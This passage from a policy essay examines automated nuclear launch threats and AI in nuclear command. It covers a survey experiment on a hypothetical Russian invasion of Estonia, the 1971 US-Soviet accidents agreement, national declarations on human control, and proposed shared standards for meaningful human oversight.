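The experiment described a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon against Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. Some participants read that Putin had ordered his armed forces to carry out this threat. Others read that AI would launch automatically if Russian early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed what Putin had done.

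| | British public, September 2023 | British public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% in both versions |
| Support for using force despite the threat | Lower with automation | No significant difference | About 9 points lower with automation |
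| Perceived risk of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

In the 2023 survey, 20% of those who read about automation strongly opposed using force, compared with 10.9% of the others. The text about automation stressed that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this line for the later groups, which weakened the contrast and made the test harder. The members of Parliament (MPs) read both versions in random order, because there were too few to split into groups.

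The MPs' answers are puzzling because automation made them less willing to fight without making them think a nuclear attack more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz, who call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent", suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, or thought that voters would more easily forgive them for backing down. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

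Participants in the scenario also knew from their own intelligence agencies that the system was on, whereas a real government might suspect a trick. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that leaders may not want to give up control, a point AI Frontiers makes about authoritarian rulers. They do not recommend such systems, but they warn that other states should prepare for someone to try one.

The findings weaken the argument for relying on design alone. NATO could keep humans in charge of all its own weapons and still face an automated threat. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz contrast the defensive purpose of the Soviet Perimeter system with automated threats that could support an invasion. A leader who wanted to invade might not think human control served the country's interest.

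Agreements might not prevent such threats either, because a leader willing to invade Estonia would probably be willing to break a pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. But the leader would have to make the threat publicly, so other states would learn of the claimed breach without inspectors. They could prepare a joint response in advance, and China's reaction might matter more to Moscow than NATO's. Safeguards that rivals can see might also help. If foreign officers had watched Russian crews turn launch keys by hand, a sudden announcement that a computer had taken over would be harder to believe.

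### The accidents agreement of 1971

The United States and the Soviet Union included domestic safeguards in a treaty, the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, which they signed on 30 September 1971. It took effect that day and has no end date. Each side promised to maintain and improve its technical and organisational safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, each would take the measures it considered necessary. They also agreed to notify each other of certain dangerous incidents and to use the hotline when a situation needed urgent clarification.

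Other agreements built on this one. France and the Soviet Union exchanged letters in July 1976 to create a similar *Agreement on Prevention of Accidental or Unauthorized Use of Nuclear Weapons*. The 1988 agreement on notice of missile tests reaffirms the 1971 obligations, according to the text reproduced in Russian Life (2009).

The 1971 agreement added a legal duty to what each state was already doing, without requiring either to reveal how its locks worked. That made the agreement easy to accept, but the duty was weak because each state judged its own compliance. It does not seem to have hurried American officials, who took until 1990 to deal with some of the warhead problems that Sandia had raised in 1974.

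The promises to notify and consult probably added more, because no state can arrange those alone. The parties also agreed to discuss amendments, so Washington and Moscow could use the agreement to raise AI without negotiating a new treaty. They might, for example, agree to tell each other when warning software malfunctions in a way the other side could notice. China is not a party, so Washington would need a separate arrangement with Beijing.

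### Matching declarations

States can also announce the same safeguard separately. GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* reports that in May 2024 Paul Dean, an American diplomat, said the United States would welcome statements on human control from China and Russia like those made by the United States, Britain and France. Xi joined Biden in such a statement six months later. In its national report to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russia said that human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association now counts statements from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea.

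The declarations still differ in how much of the process they cover. India's declaration and the Biden-Xi statement mention only decisions, and Russia does not say which steps its "decisive role" covers.

The newest declaration is broader but less clear. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him insisting that competition over AI would not affect the understanding. The agreement would extend the principle to conventional war, where an AI-guided strike might hit nuclear forces. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), published eight days after Bessent's statement,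 pointed out that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

Declarations are useful mainly for telling a government's own officials, and its rival's, what it expects of them. They are weak evidence of what a state will do, because even a state that plans to be fast has a reason to announce that it will be safe. In the assurance game, such a state gets 3 if its rival is safe and only 1 if its rival is fast. A declaration carries more weight when the state also gives something up or makes a visible change, as Bush did in 1991 by bringing weapons home.

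### Exchanges on safety practice

Rivals could go further by telling each other how they test military AI. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official who also contributed to Sisson's collection, proposes that the United States and China exchange their principles for testing AI in surveillance, command systems and weapons, along with documents on the process but not the code. Kahl also suggests:

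- a shared list of the ways in which such systems can fail
- notice of exercises that involve AI, followed by a report on the safety lessons
- agreed checks to show that a message on an official channel is not a fake
- a promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's NC3

Such exchanges could improve a state's own safeguards, because one country's near miss may reveal a fault that the other has not yet encountered. They could also provide some of the reassurance that a secret safeguard cannot. A detailed account of how an armed force tests its warning software could be invented, but less easily than a one-sentence pledge.

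Kahl warns that a state open enough about its safeguards to build confidence may also expose weaknesses or help spies. For instance, an attacker would learn how to fool a warning program from a list of the conditions in which it fails. Officials would probably share general methods and old incidents but withhold the faults that matter most.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy report in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the Trump-Xi summit in Washington in September ended without a formal agreement on AI, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line. As a first step, both governments then confirmed that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents. They also planned an AI dialogue for November and a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,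 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear whether either side would use the channel to report a fault in nuclear warning software, and an officer who has to decide that during an alert may well choose to say nothing.

### Common standards for human control

The most ambitious mixed approach is to agree on what each state's safeguards must achieve. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative agreements must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. Lin points out that the principle alone would permit a fully automated chain from satellite data to a confident recommendation, provided the president made the final decision.

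A standard could close this gap by setting conditions for human review, such as a minimum time, or by adopting the numerical limit on accidental launch that Saltini and Pan proposed in War on the Rocks. Each government would choose its own equipment and keep the details secret. The standard would give rivals a shared definition of "safe", which safeguards designed by each state alone do not provide. Each side needs that definition to judge whether the other has done what it agreed to do.

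Even the terms are disputed. Lin prefers "meaningful human control" to simpler phrases because it directs attention to what the person does, and Pakistan supports it too. In December 2024 Russia opposed using that term, "context-appropriate human control" and several others in international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. Russia may be protecting its freedom of action, but the complaint is fair, and the best reply would be to supply a definition. American and Chinese experts have begun to work on vocabulary by compiling parallel lists of terms, one of which appears in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*.

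Negotiators could also agree on a standard so low that everyone already meets it, or on one that suits only some command systems. For example, a rule that gives a president three minutes to review a warning would have little effect in India's slower and more collective system. A state could also meet the standard in exercises but abandon it in a crisis, when its officers would be under the most pressure to act quickly.

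Standards for human control would help most in the assurance game, where states want to act safely if their rivals do. These standards would not remove the temptation to track a rival's submarines or plan strikes on its command posts, because a state can do both with people fully in control.
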